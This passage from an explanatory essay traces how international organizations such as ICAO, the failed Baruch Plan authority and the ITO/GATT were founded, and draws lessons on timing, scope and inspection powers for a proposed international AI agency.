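# How international organizations were founded, and what their history suggests for an AI agency

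## How an international organization comes into being

An international organization is a standing body whose members are governments, with its own decision-making organ and usually its own staff. Examples are the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which writes common rules for air travel, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A few dozen such bodies existed in the 1940s and many hundreds exist today, according to *The Making of Global Governance*, the opening chapter of a political-science book on how they originate. Governments have founded them in several ways. The most formal is a founding treaty, or statute, which sets out the organization's purposes, organs and powers.

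A growing number of political and business leaders want an organization of this kind for AI. Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that an international body should ultimately coordinate the leading AI efforts and, when necessary, help slow them. In September 2026, twenty-two leaders and ministers signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement on the Finnish president's website asking UN member states to explore creating an international institution. Two months later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He did not explicitly ask for an agency. The United States is opposed. President Trump told the UN that his country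 "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

Governments have gone through the political process of founding an international organization hundreds of times. Those attempts offer evidence about how long an AI agency would take to set up, what its founders would have to leave out to get agreement, and whether a body that starts small can gain serious powers later.

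### Founding by treaty

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a 1969 treaty, sets out the rules for making treaties. Article 4 limits it to treaties that states conclude after it took effect, so it does not formally govern the older statutes. This matters little in practice, because its drafters mostly wrote down existing custom.

Every founding starts with a proposal, which may be no more than a speech or a letter. A proposal leads to a negotiation only if it has a sponsor, meaning one or a few states willing to put money or political effort into it. An official can do some of this work, but officials leave office. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Guterres leaves at the end of December 2026, five weeks after he appealed for the talks.

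Next, a small group drafts the statute. The group may be two or three governments, or the staff of an existing organization. It has more influence than its size suggests, because everyone who arrives later has to react to its draft. *The Making of Global Governance* describes this as shifting the status quo. Governments that would have preferred no organization now have to make a counter-offer or accept the draft. Even officials who only provide secretarial services for the talks affect what information reaches the delegates.

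All the invited states then meet at a conference to amend the draft and adopt it, by a two-thirds vote unless they agree on another rule. The best-known example is the Bretton Woods conference of July 1944, which founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. About 700 representatives of forty-four countries negotiated for three weeks in a New Hampshire hotel and signed on the last day. British and American officials had been trading drafts for about two years before the conference opened, so reaching agreement took much longer than three weeks.

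A state that signs the treaty confirms its text and signals that it intends to join. Where the treaty calls for ratification, as statutes usually do, signing does not yet bind the state to the treaty's duties. In the meantime, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires only that the state not defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

Ratification is the formal act by which a signatory accepts the treaty as binding. Each government follows its own constitution in ratifying; in the United States, the president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. A state that did not sign can usually join later by accession, which has the same effect. A government that dislikes one clause can try to exempt itself with a reservation, but when the treaty is the statute of an organization, the default rule is that the organization's competent organ must accept the reservation. Governments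 therefore have to do most of their bargaining earlier, over the draft.

The treaty starts to bind on the date it enters into force. The treaty sets the condition for this, usually a number of ratifications and sometimes a list of states that must be among them. A low number lets the organization start early, perhaps without the countries that matter most, while a high number or a list of indispensable members makes it wait for the slowest government whose ratification is needed.

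After that, the members hold a first session, where they elect a governing board, appoint a head and vote on a budget. While waiting for ratifications, founders have used two kinds of interim body. A preparatory commission readies staff, rules and a budget before the statute takes effect, while a provisional organization also begins the planned work. The first offices can be modest. The journalist Ludwig Siegele writes in *A global agency to oversee AI is a tall order* that the European nuclear research organization CERN started in 1952 in unused offices at the University of Copenhagen, and that the IAEA worked out of a Vienna hotel until 1979.

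Founders usually lose the most time during ratification. Unlike delegates at a conference, parliaments and ministries have no closing date, and each can wait to see what the others do. The Vienna Convention itself is an extreme example. It needed thirty-five ratifications, and LegaCarta's treaty database entry, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, dates its signature to 23 May 1969 and its entry into force to 27 January 1980, ten years and eight months later. A 1986 treaty that extends the same rules to agreements with international organizations also needs thirty-five states, and the United Nations' record of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986) still listed it as not in force in July 2025.

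Neither of these treaties founded an organization, and no government was in a hurry for them. Governments can move faster when they badly want a body. The International Monetary Fund's statute took effect in December 1945, seventeen months after signature. Even with a world war ending and a dominant sponsor, that took far longer than the three-week conference. Guterres's year might be enough to produce a text for AI, but if that text were a treaty, the year would leave little or no time for ratification.

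### Quicker legal routes

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that treaties will be out of reach for many AI issues in the short and medium term, and that governments will begin with nonbinding agreements instead. Founders can avoid or postpone a treaty in several ways, but doing so has three legal drawbacks.

An international organization can have legal personality, which lets it own property, hire people and sign agreements in its own name. It can also have the power to place duties on members, and the right to inspect, which lets it enter a site or demand records against the host's wishes.

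| Route | Example | Legal personality | Duties on members | Right to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding treaty | International Monetary Fund | Its own | Yes, for states that ratify | Only if the treaty grants it |
| Decision of an existing organization | International Energy Agency | Usually the host's | Only those the host's statute allows | Normally by consent |
| UN General Assembly resolution | UN Development Programme | Usually the UN's | None beyond paying the UN budget | By consent |
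| UN Security Council resolution | UN Special Commission on Iraq | Usually the UN's | Yes, if the Council makes its decision binding | Yes, even over objections |
| Communiqué of leaders or central bankers | Financial Action Task Force | None from the communiqué | Political commitments only | By consent |

An existing organization can set up a new one quickly by its own decision because it already has a payroll, a building and a legal basis. The International Energy Agency (IEA) began this way inside the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. But the existing organization cannot give the new one powers it lacks itself. IEA members took on their duty to hold emergency oil stocks in a separate treaty.

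Existing international organizations often help to found new ones. *The Making of Global Governance* examines a random sample of 180 organizations and finds that staff of older organizations took part in creating about 65 percent of today's total. Before 1945 states created new organizations without them, but since the 1950s states have done so in only a minority of cases. The 65 percent counts any participation, from supplying information to designing nearly the whole organization, so it is not the share of organizations that were legally created by another.

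The General Assembly can create a body by vote, without ratification. It set up the UN Development Programme this way, based on proposals from the UN's own staff, and the programme now works with poor countries around the world. A body created by resolution can therefore run a large operation if governments welcome and fund it. In 2025 the Assembly used the same route to create a scientific panel on AI, whose forty members Guterres announced in *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*.

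Only the Security Council can impose inspectors on a state that has not agreed to them. In 1991, for example, it created a Special Commission to inspect Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles. To use this power, the Council must determine that there is a threat to peace, and any of its five permanent members can veto the decision. Companies in the United States and China build most frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Both countries are permanent members, so the Council could not send inspectors to either one without its consent.

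An international organization can also begin with a communiqué, a joint statement in which leaders, ministers or central bankers announce that they have set up a group. The Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, was founded this way in the late 1980s. A few wealthy democracies ran the process, and staff from bodies such as Interpol and the International Monetary Fund had essentially no part in it. This method is fast because few people have to agree, but what they agree on binds no one until each country puts it into its own law.

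The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Prime Minister of Canada published, resembles a communiqué, except that companies signed it too. Six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and pointed to an existing network of evaluation bodies as one means. Officials can start on that work at once, but the declaration gives them no right to enter a data centre.

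### Four kinds of power

Much of the disagreement about whether an AI agency is feasible comes from people picturing different powers. There are four powers to distinguish.

*Assessing evidence* means reviewing what researchers know and reporting it to governments. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does this, and so will the UN's AI panel. Such a body needs experts and some money. Governments give up very little, since they remain free to ignore the report.

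*Setting standards* means writing common rules. These may or may not be binding, and the organization may rely wholly on its members to apply them through their own law. Governments now have to agree on a text, and a state could lose out if its companies do things differently.

*Verifying compliance* means checking whether members do what they promised, by inspection, measurement or audit. At this step, an organization needs access to places and records that states and firms prefer to keep closed. The standard example is the IAEA's system of accounting and inspections for nuclear material, known as safeguards.

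*Imposing consequences* means making a violator worse off, for example by suspending its membership, withholding a benefit or authorizing sanctions. Few organizations can do much of this themselves, and an inspectorate may only be able to report a breach to another body. Withholding a benefit is easier to arrange than imposing a penalty, and Altman's later proposal takes this approach. *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that he wants a forum that makes the technology available to nations and companies that take part and follow the rules.

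An organization can have some of these powers without the others. It may set standards but have no means of checking compliance, or verify compliance but have no way to respond to a violation. The order above runs roughly from the powers governments concede easily to those they rarely concede, though a small group of like-minded states can sometimes penalize outsiders without having any inspectors. International organizations can also be useful by providing services rather than exercising power over members. CERN, which often appears in lists of models for AI, does joint research, and the Carnegie Endowment's list of functions for AI governance includes sharing the technology's benefits.

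The September 2026 call proposes an institution able to set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI models cross certain capability thresholds. Enabling verification could mean sending inspectors or publishing methods for national authorities to use. The proposed powers leave out the hardest part, which is imposing consequences on a state that breaks the rules.

### How to read the cases

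People who argue from history tend to pick well-known organizations, which are well known because they lasted. This distorts the evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that governments make twenty modest proposals and five ambitious ones, and that eight of the modest ones and two of the ambitious ones succeed. Someone who studies only the ten survivors will find that eight started modestly, and may conclude that starting modestly helped them succeed. But the success rate is 40 percent in both groups, so modesty made no difference, and we can only see this by counting the fifteen failures as well.

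An account of how international organizations are founded therefore has to include failures. Some proposals never get a sponsor, some statutes are signed but never ratified by enough states, and some organizations start work but never use their formal powers. Proposals that never get a sponsor are the hardest to study, because they leave few documents and no staff to write their history.

Random sampling reduces selection bias but does not eliminate it. *The Making of Global Governance* draws its sample at random from a yearbook of international organizations, so famous cases such as Bretton Woods get no more weight than a regional fisheries commission. But the yearbook does not list organizations that were proposed and never created, so the book adds comparisons with some of these, and with others that were created but did not survive.

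Averages from such a sample may also mislead about AI. Only about 13 percent of the organizations deal with high politics, meaning matters close to a state's security or survival. On these matters, according to the same chapter, states tend to control the design themselves and delegate little. Frontier AI probably belongs in this group because of its military and cyber uses. If so, the typical organization, which handles trade, health or education, is the wrong comparison, and only a small number of cases are relevant.

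Those few cases differ from one another in nearly every respect that might matter. Forty-four countries negotiated at Bretton Woods, while a universal body today has to satisfy almost two hundred. Some founders had just come through a war or a price shock, while others had had years of calm. Governments owned nearly all the nuclear technology that the IAEA was to inspect, whereas private companies own most frontier AI. The cases are therefore too few and too different to be used to calculate an AI agency's odds of success. A single case can show that something is possible and by what steps it happened. An obstacle that stopped founders in several otherwise dissimilar cases deserves more weight than any one success.

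## ICAO and its provisional predecessor

Delegates from 54 nations met in Chicago from 1 November to 7 December 1944 to settle how civil aviation would work after the war. Fifty-two could vote, while Denmark and Thailand had observers. The delegates agreed on a statute for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), but not on the worldwide deal on air routes that their host, President Franklin Roosevelt, had wanted most.

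The delegates had earlier agreements to build on. A convention signed in Paris in 1919 already had a standing commission with 33 member states, and eleven states had ratified a similar convention signed in Havana in 1928. According to ICAO's history of the conference, the delegates took on the Paris commission's secretary general, Albert Roper, as a consultant. Common technical rules for flying were therefore familiar, but states had not yet agreed on who could sell tickets between which cities.

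### Four plans

The United States would end the war with most of the world's transport aircraft, because Britain had concentrated its factories on fighters and bombers. Britain and the rest of the Commonwealth controlled many of the places where those aircraft would need to land. Domogala's *Back to the Future* quotes a 1941 British government report that described a choice "between Americanization and internationalization".

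The introduction to the Chicago conference proceedings, republished by ICAO, compares four drafts that governments brought to the conference. The United States wanted airlines to compete freely and proposed an organization with only technical and consultative powers. Britain wanted an international authority that would allocate routes, fix fares and decide how many flights each airline could operate. Canada offered a compromise, an authority with similar powers that would have to follow set formulas in using them. Australia and New Zealand went furthest, proposing that the main international routes belong to a single airline that all nations would own and run together.

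A committee rejected the Australian and New Zealand plan early. Canada's compromise was closer to the British plan than to the American one, since it gave an international body control over routes and flights. Adolf Berle, who led the American delegation and chaired the conference, said at the start that his government would accept a world body for technical standards but not for commerce.

### The Soviet absence

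The Soviet Union withdrew six days before the opening. That November, Time magazine reported that the six Soviet delegates had reached Winnipeg before turning back. The official reason was that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which Moscow considered hostile, would attend. The State Department did not believe this and asked for the real reason.

*The Soviet Attitude in the Creation of the Postwar Aviation Order* (Takada, 2010) connects the decision to a policy of closed airspace. Throughout the war, the Soviet government had restricted flights over its territory, even by the allies who were supplying it. In August 1944 its negotiators told the Americans that foreign airliners would have to hand over their passengers to Soviet aircraft at the border. Berle concluded that the conference might reach agreement only if it left the Soviet Union out. Takada's explanation fits Soviet conduct well,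 but diplomats at the time offered other explanations. The British ambassador in Moscow, for example, suspected that the Soviets wanted to stay out of the quarrel between Britain and the United States.

The conference left a seat on the new organization's council empty for the Soviet Union, which did not join for 26 years. It deposited its adherence on 15 October 1970, and this took effect a month later, according to the UN treaty series entry *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1971). Even then, it objected to clauses on colonial territories and on which states could join.

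ICAO's founders could start without the Soviet Union because Soviet civil aviation was less developed and other airlines could fly around Soviet territory. An AI agency that the United States refused to join would be more like a Chicago conference without the Americans, because so many of the leading AI companies are based there.

### How the delegates reached agreement

The dispute came down to what negotiators called the five freedoms of the air. Suppose an American airline flies from New York to Cairo by way of London:

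1. It may cross a country on the way without landing.
2. It may land there to refuel or make repairs, without picking anyone up.
3. It may carry passengers from New York to London.
4. It may carry passengers from London to New York.
5. It may sell seats from London to Cairo.

The dispute was over the fifth freedom, an airline's right to carry passengers between two foreign countries on a route to or from its own. A long flight makes more money if the airline can refill empty seats along the way, but a British airline might have carried any passenger who boards in London for Cairo. Both governments accepted some limit on this traffic but could not agree on a formula for it.

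From 12 to 20 November the American, British and Canadian delegations met almost continuously behind closed doors, and the open committee meetings stopped. Britain gave up a good deal. The joint draft no longer let the organization allocate routes, and it left fares mostly to associations of airlines. The organization could set a fare itself if airlines ignored its recommendation, but any state concerned could block it. The delegations had still not agreed on the number of flights when the talks broke down over the fifth freedom.

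Roosevelt and Winston Churchill took over the negotiations by telegram. On 22 November, according to the Churchill Archives Centre's summary, Churchill proposed that if the Americans could not confirm a compromise reached five days earlier, the delegates should settle the points they agreed on and postpone the rest. Roosevelt warned him that Congress might become less generous with wartime aid. The warning did not work. By 2 December the British delegation had moved to approve the technical decisions and refer the unfinished business to the new organization's council, and Roosevelt was still appealing for something more substantial.

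The Americans resolved the impasse by proposing to put the freedoms into separate agreements, which each state could choose whether to sign. The conference ended with four main agreements.

| Agreement | Contents | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Convention on International Civil Aviation | Sovereignty over airspace, general rules for flying, statute of ICAO | Took effect on 4 April 1947 |
| Transit Agreement | Freedoms 1 and 2 | 36 states had accepted it by June 1947 |
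| Transport Agreement | All five freedoms | Never had more than 17 states |
| Interim Agreement | A provisional organization | Took effect on 6 June 1945 |

The Convention confirmed that every state has sovereignty over the airspace above its territory, so a foreign airline needs permission to run a scheduled service there. Without a general agreement on traffic, governments had to trade these permissions with one another. The conference had prepared for this by drafting a standard form for agreements between two countries.

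Britain and the United States settled their own dispute in Bermuda on 11 February 1946. The Americans accepted that both governments would have to approve fares, which the airlines would propose through their trade association. The British dropped their demand to fix the number of flights in advance and accepted fifth-freedom traffic on named routes, subject to general principles and later review. Many other governments used the agreement as a model.

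The United States then abandoned the Transport Agreement, its own proposal, in July 1946. The State Department said it could not rely on the agreement to get routes for American airlines and would negotiate with countries individually, according to the news report *Chicago Air Agreement*. On the same day, the Senate approved ratification of the Convention.

### The provisional organization

The American invitation had already proposed an interim council. The organizers expected that ratifying a full convention could take up to three years, but airlines wanted to start flying as soon as the war allowed.

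The *Interim Agreement on International Civil Aviation* (1944) created the Provisional International Civil Aviation Organization, or PICAO, as a body "of a technical and advisory nature" with its seat in Canada. The organization could last three years at most. Every member had one vote in an Interim Assembly, which chose an Interim Council of up to 21 states. The Council had to include the leading states in air transport, those that provided many of the facilities for air navigation, and enough others to represent every major region. Council representatives could not have a financial interest in an international airline.

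The conference elected the first Council itself, on its second-to-last day, and the result nearly caused a new crisis. Latin American states won seven seats, while India, with 400 million people, won none. Norway offered to give its seat to India. Cuba's delegate then offered Cuba's seat instead, though he had not had time to ask his government, and the conference accepted.

PICAO could recommend standards but could not impose them, and it could arbitrate a dispute only if all the parties asked. Under the Interim Agreement, its air transport committee also had to study and report on the questions that the Chicago conference had failed to settle. The committee's subjects included international ownership of the main routes. The losing side at Chicago could therefore continue the argument within PICAO, but gained little else. Governments tried three more times over the next three years to negotiate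 a general commercial agreement under PICAO, and failed each time.

The Interim Agreement and the Convention each needed acceptance by 26 states. The Interim Agreement reached that number in six months, and the Convention took 27 months. One reason is that the Interim Agreement committed governments to much less, because it set up a temporary body that could only advise them. Another is that some governments could accept it by a simpler procedure. The United States treated it as an executive agreement, which does not need Senate approval, and accepted it in February 1945. It deposited its ratification of the Convention eighteen months later.

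A Canadian committee prepared the agenda and papers for the Interim Council, which first met on 15 August 1945. Two days later the council elected Edward Warner, an American aviation official who had been a delegate at Chicago, as its president, and it appointed Roper as secretary general. The first meeting came eleven months after the American invitation and about a year and a half after Canada circulated its draft treaty. Measured from the first formal proposal to the start of work, ICAO's time to operation would be about a year and a half if PICAO counts and about three years if it does not.

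According to ICAO's account of the provisional years, an early task for PICAO was to revise the 188 pages of draft technical annexes that the Chicago conference had produced on subjects such as air traffic control, airworthiness and crew licensing. States had sent in comments, and specialists met in Montreal from September 1945 to make the revisions. Airlines and governments could already use the drafts as a guide, although nobody had formally adopted them.

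In November 1945 the Council divided the world into ten regions and began to organize meetings where governments decided which airports, weather reports and navigation aids each region needed. The North Atlantic was urgent because the wartime air forces that had run many of the services aircraft relied on there were withdrawing. PICAO had 85 staff in January 1946 and 190 by the end of the year, most of them at desks lent by the Canadian government. Forty-four member states attended its only Assembly, in May and June 1946.

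The 26th state ratified the Convention on 5 March 1947, and it took effect thirty days later, on 4 April. PICAO became ICAO the same day. The new organization kept Warner and Roper, the Montreal offices and the revised annexes, and it held its first Assembly in May. Its members had already worked together for almost two years, so their daily work changed little. But the Council gained the power to adopt standards with legal effect, which PICAO had never had.

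### How ICAO's standards bind

ICAO's Council adopts standards by a two-thirds vote and publishes them as annexes to the Convention. An annex takes effect unless a majority of member states disapprove within a set period. No parliament has to ratify it, so ICAO can change technical rules much more easily than its members could change the Convention.

*Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*, a 2013 ICAO Council paper, defines a standard as a specification that all states need to apply in the same way for the safety or regularity of air navigation, and to which states "will conform". A recommended practice is one where uniformity is only desirable, and states "will endeavour to conform". But under Article 38 of the Convention, a state that finds it impractical to comply with a standard can depart from it, as long as it immediately notifies ICAO of the difference.

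Any government can exempt itself from an ICAO standard by sending a letter, but a government whose requirements fall below ICAO's minimum standards risks having its aircraft or pilots refused abroad. The Convention obliges other states to recognize its airworthiness certificates and crew licences only if its requirements are at least as strict as those minimums. Airlines also need the same signals and procedures wherever they land, so most states gain from following the common rule even when nobody checks.

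The twelve draft annexes of 1944 have grown to nineteen, which contain more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices. ICAO now has 193 members.

The duty to report differences has worked less well. ICAO's 2013 paper called the situation "far from satisfactory". Many civil aviation authorities had no procedure for finding out where their rules differed from ICAO's standards, and frequent amendments made it hard to keep up. ICAO took an average of 22 months to publish the differences that states did report. When a government reported nothing, other states could not tell whether it met the standard or had never checked.

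### Audits after half a century

For its first five decades ICAO had no regular programme for checking whether governments supervised their airlines properly. ICAO's history of the audit programme begins in 1992, when the Assembly expressed concern that some states might be struggling with this supervision. The US Federal Aviation Administration also began assessing foreign governments against ICAO's standards that year. If a government failed, the FAA could stop that country's airlines from adding flights to the United States. Governments now faced the prospect of inspection by a powerful member if ICAO did not inspect them itself.

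ICAO began voluntary safety audits in 1996. The heads of national aviation authorities met in Montreal in November 1997 to plan a stronger program, and on 2 October 1998 the Assembly approved compulsory audits of every member from 1 January 1999. Warwick described these in *Flight International* as the organization's first "enforcement" powers. The members feared that competitors would exploit the results commercially, so they agreed that nobody should use them for anything but safety.

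The auditors examine whether a government can license crews, certify aircraft and supervise its airlines. They do not inspect every aircraft. The audits at first covered three annexes. The Assembly added three more in 2001 and later extended the audits to all safety-related provisions. In 2006 the national aviation heads agreed to publish results on ICAO's website, and in 2013 ICAO moved to continuous monitoring, in which it uses information on risk to decide where to send auditors.

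ICAO gained the power to audit states through Assembly resolutions and a budget, without amending the Convention. The change was therefore quick once governments wanted it, but its legal basis was open to dispute. Some states occasionally refused to recognize ICAO's mandate on grounds of sovereignty. ICAO cannot ground an airline itself. It can report that a government's supervision has serious gaps, and other governments can then decide whether to admit that country's airlines.

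### What leaving out traffic rights achieved and what it cost

It is fairly clear that ICAO could not have started in 1945 or 1947 with control over routes and fares. Three weeks of bargaining at Chicago produced no formula, even with the president and the prime minister involved, and neither did three later attempts. The number of states that accepted each separate agreement is also a rough measure of its support, and twice as many accepted the two transit freedoms as ever accepted all five. If the Convention had included all five, many governments would probably have delayed ratification or stayed out.

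This evidence is limited because the Transport Agreement tested only the American answer to the traffic question. States never had the chance to sign a separate agreement along British lines. The two countries' sacrifices in accepting the omission were also unequal. Britain gave up the powerful authority it had wanted, while the United States gave up Roosevelt's multilateral market but got the technical body it had wanted from the start.

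It also mattered that technical standards were easy to separate from commercial rights. Pilots can use the same radio procedures whether or not their airline is allowed to sell seats from London to Cairo. While the heads of delegation argued, ten technical subcommittees kept working and finished their drafts. Governments could also tolerate leaving commercial rights out, since any two of them could make their own deal on routes.

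The drawback was that the commercial question never came back to ICAO. Governments still exchange most traffic rights country by country, which favours those with large markets to offer. The United States did not begin signing "open skies" agreements, which remove most limits on airlines, until 1992. By 2019 it had more than 125, and was still negotiating with one partner at a time for what Roosevelt had hoped to get in a single conference. ICAO's powers did grow, but in safety, where it already had a mandate and a staff.

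For AI, it therefore matters which question the founders postpone. The delegates at Chicago postponed commerce and kept safety, which was the main purpose of the technical rules. The hardest question for an AI agency is likely to be whether anyone may limit or inspect the most capable models, which is itself a safety question. Founders who left it out could still get an organization with useful common standards, but ICAO's history gives little reason to expect that the power to limit or inspect models would follow by itself.

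## Organizations that failed at founding

ICAO's founders were able to create an organization by dropping the question they could not settle. Founders in two other fields in the 1940s kept their hardest questions in the text, and neither organization opened. The United States proposed the first, an atomic authority, to the UN in 1946, and governments signed the charter of the second, the International Trade Organization, in Havana in 1948. A later attempt collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected a protocol that would have added inspections to the treaty banning biological weapons.

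### The Baruch Plan

In December 1945, four months after Hiroshima, Stalin agreed to a UN commission on atomic energy. The General Assembly created it in January 1946, and the American government needed a proposal to put before it. Secretary of State James Byrnes gave the job to a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, who brought in five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power agency. They included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb. In March they completed *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (U.S. State Department, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

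The consultants did not believe inspections alone could work. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN that would own the raw materials for atomic energy, mine and refine them, and operate every plant with a military use. States could still run power reactors, with fuel and a licence from the Authority. The Authority would spread its own plants among several countries, so no single state would hold them all if the scheme broke down.

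This division between safe and dangerous work depended partly on the consultants' guess that mixing in another isotope would "denature" reactor fuel, making it useless for bombs. Other scientists criticized the idea soon after publication, and it did not work out, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021).

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work and changed the plan before he spoke at the UN on 14 June 1946. He left mining and refining to private companies, which the Authority would inspect, so that the Authority would own or manage only the dangerous activities. He also wanted guaranteed punishment for violators that no Security Council veto could block. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable home from Australia's foreign minister,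 quotes him as saying, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements."

The order of the steps mattered at least as much as the veto. Baruch wanted to survey raw materials first, including those in the Soviet Union, and then transfer control to the Authority in stages. The United States would give up its bombs only at the end. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had also left the bombs until last, and it set no date for the United States to stop making more. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn where Soviet uranium was and then walk away having given up little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same complaint, saying that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to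 play.

Five days later, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require all existing ones to be destroyed within three months of its entry into force. Controls would come only afterwards. Each state would punish violations under its own law, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had atomic bombs, so it would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

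At the same meeting, Australia, Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico backed the American proposals, according to a Soviet press report that the US ambassador in Moscow relayed to Washington (Smith 1946). Gromyko later rejected the proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts" (quoted by OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office). On 30 December the UN commission adopted its report, which included the veto ban, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946) wrote in the *New York Herald Tribune* that Gromyko would probably oppose the report in the Security Council.

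The ten votes had little practical value because the commission answered to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. ICAO's founders had managed without the Soviet Union, but an atomic authority could not, because the Soviet Union was the country most likely to build the next bomb. In June 1947 Gromyko presented a fuller Soviet plan for control, but Time magazine found little new in it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952. The IAEA, which did eventually open, came from a much narrower American proposal made in 1953.

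### Whether a better plan could have worked

One reading is that Baruch asked for too much. The consultants had relied more on openness and cooperation than on punishment, and Baruch replaced this with a public fight over the veto. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the fight was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war whatever the UN's voting rules were. Baruch had also told the American public that the veto issue was essential, which left him little room to back down. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, cites a related argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

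The other reading is that no plan could have overcome the rivalry. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Papers from his archive show that he and his foreign minister followed the UN talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. Many American officials were no keener on an agreement, because they saw the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army and expected their monopoly to last for years. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the US administration had given up hope of a deal by mid-1946 and was negotiating for propaganda.

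Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had several causes, each sufficient on its own, so better staff work or a more tactful delegate would not have changed the result. Changing it would have taken something much larger, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two countries equal in both atomic and conventional forces.

The second reading has more evidence, though most of it concerns the American side because historians have had less access to Soviet records. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his bomb, but added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". By that account, each leader refused partly because of what he expected the other to do, and a different order of steps might have changed those expectations a little. The deeper problem would have remained, because inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also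 have shown the United States where to bomb the Soviet programme.

If several causes were each enough to make the plan fail, its failure is also weak evidence against ambitious plans in general, because a modest plan would have needed agreement from the same two governments.

### The International Trade Organization and the GATT

The United States proposed the International Trade Organization (ITO) as a trade body alongside the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. It drafted the first text of the ITO's statute, but then failed to join. More than fifty governments signed the statute, known as the Havana Charter, in March 1948.

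Only one of the charter's nine chapters dealt with tariffs and other trade barriers. Others covered employment, economic development, cartels and agreements on commodities such as wheat and tin. Poorer countries wanted freedom to protect new industries, Britain wanted to keep its preferences for the Commonwealth, and the United States kept its farm export subsidies outside the organization's control. The negotiators met such demands largely by writing exceptions. The University of Warwick's history of the charter describes the result as statements of an ideal with a catalogue of exceptions.

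Truman sent the charter to Congress on 28 April 1949, thirteen months after the signing, and asked for authority to join (Truman 1949). The compromise that had won over delegates in Havana gave two opposing camps in Washington reasons to reject it. Protectionists thought the charter would open the American market too far, while critics whom Global Issues' *Trade Multilateralism Set Back yet Again* (2018) calls "perfectionists" thought it had too many loopholes to count as free trade. Companies also complained that it did too little to protect their foreign investments.

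Congress never voted on the International Trade Organization's charter. The Truman administration dropped it in December 1950, six months into the Korean War, and the other signatories gave up too, since few saw any point in a trade organization without the largest trading country. Party control of Congress cannot be the main explanation, though Global Issues and the Warwick history both point to a Republican Congress, because Democrats had won back both houses in November 1948, before Truman submitted the charter. Toye, in *The International Trade Organization*, attributes the failure mainly to domestic opposition in general.

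Part of the plan for the International Trade Organization (ITO) survived because governments acted on it before the organization existed. In 1947, while the ITO's charter was still in draft, twenty-three governments negotiated tariff cuts in Geneva. They wrote the cuts into the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which was meant to serve only until the ITO opened. They also included rules much like those in the charter's chapter on trade barriers, so that nobody could undo the cuts by other means.

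Two legal choices let the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) take effect quickly. Truman accepted it under powers that Congress had already given him to negotiate tariffs, so it needed no new vote. Governments also applied it only provisionally from January 1948, and had to follow many of its rules only as far as their existing laws allowed, so they could join without first changing those laws.

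The GATT had no statute creating an organization, and it formally had "contracting parties" rather than members. Its staff came from the preparatory commission that the Havana conference had set up for the ITO, and that commission kept working for decades even though the ITO was never established. Governments held eight rounds of trade negotiations under the GATT. The last created the World Trade Organization (WTO), which opened in 1995, almost half a century after the Havana conference.

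PICAO, the provisional aviation body, handed over to ICAO within two years. The GATT shows that a stopgap can also last if the permanent organization is never created, provided it does something its members want. The GATT's limits lasted too. It left out the charter's rules on cartels and employment, and until 1995 a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it.

### The biological weapons protocol

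The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors and created no organization to run it. In 1994 its members set up a negotiating body, the Ad Hoc Group, to consider remedies, including possible verification measures. The group began work in 1995.

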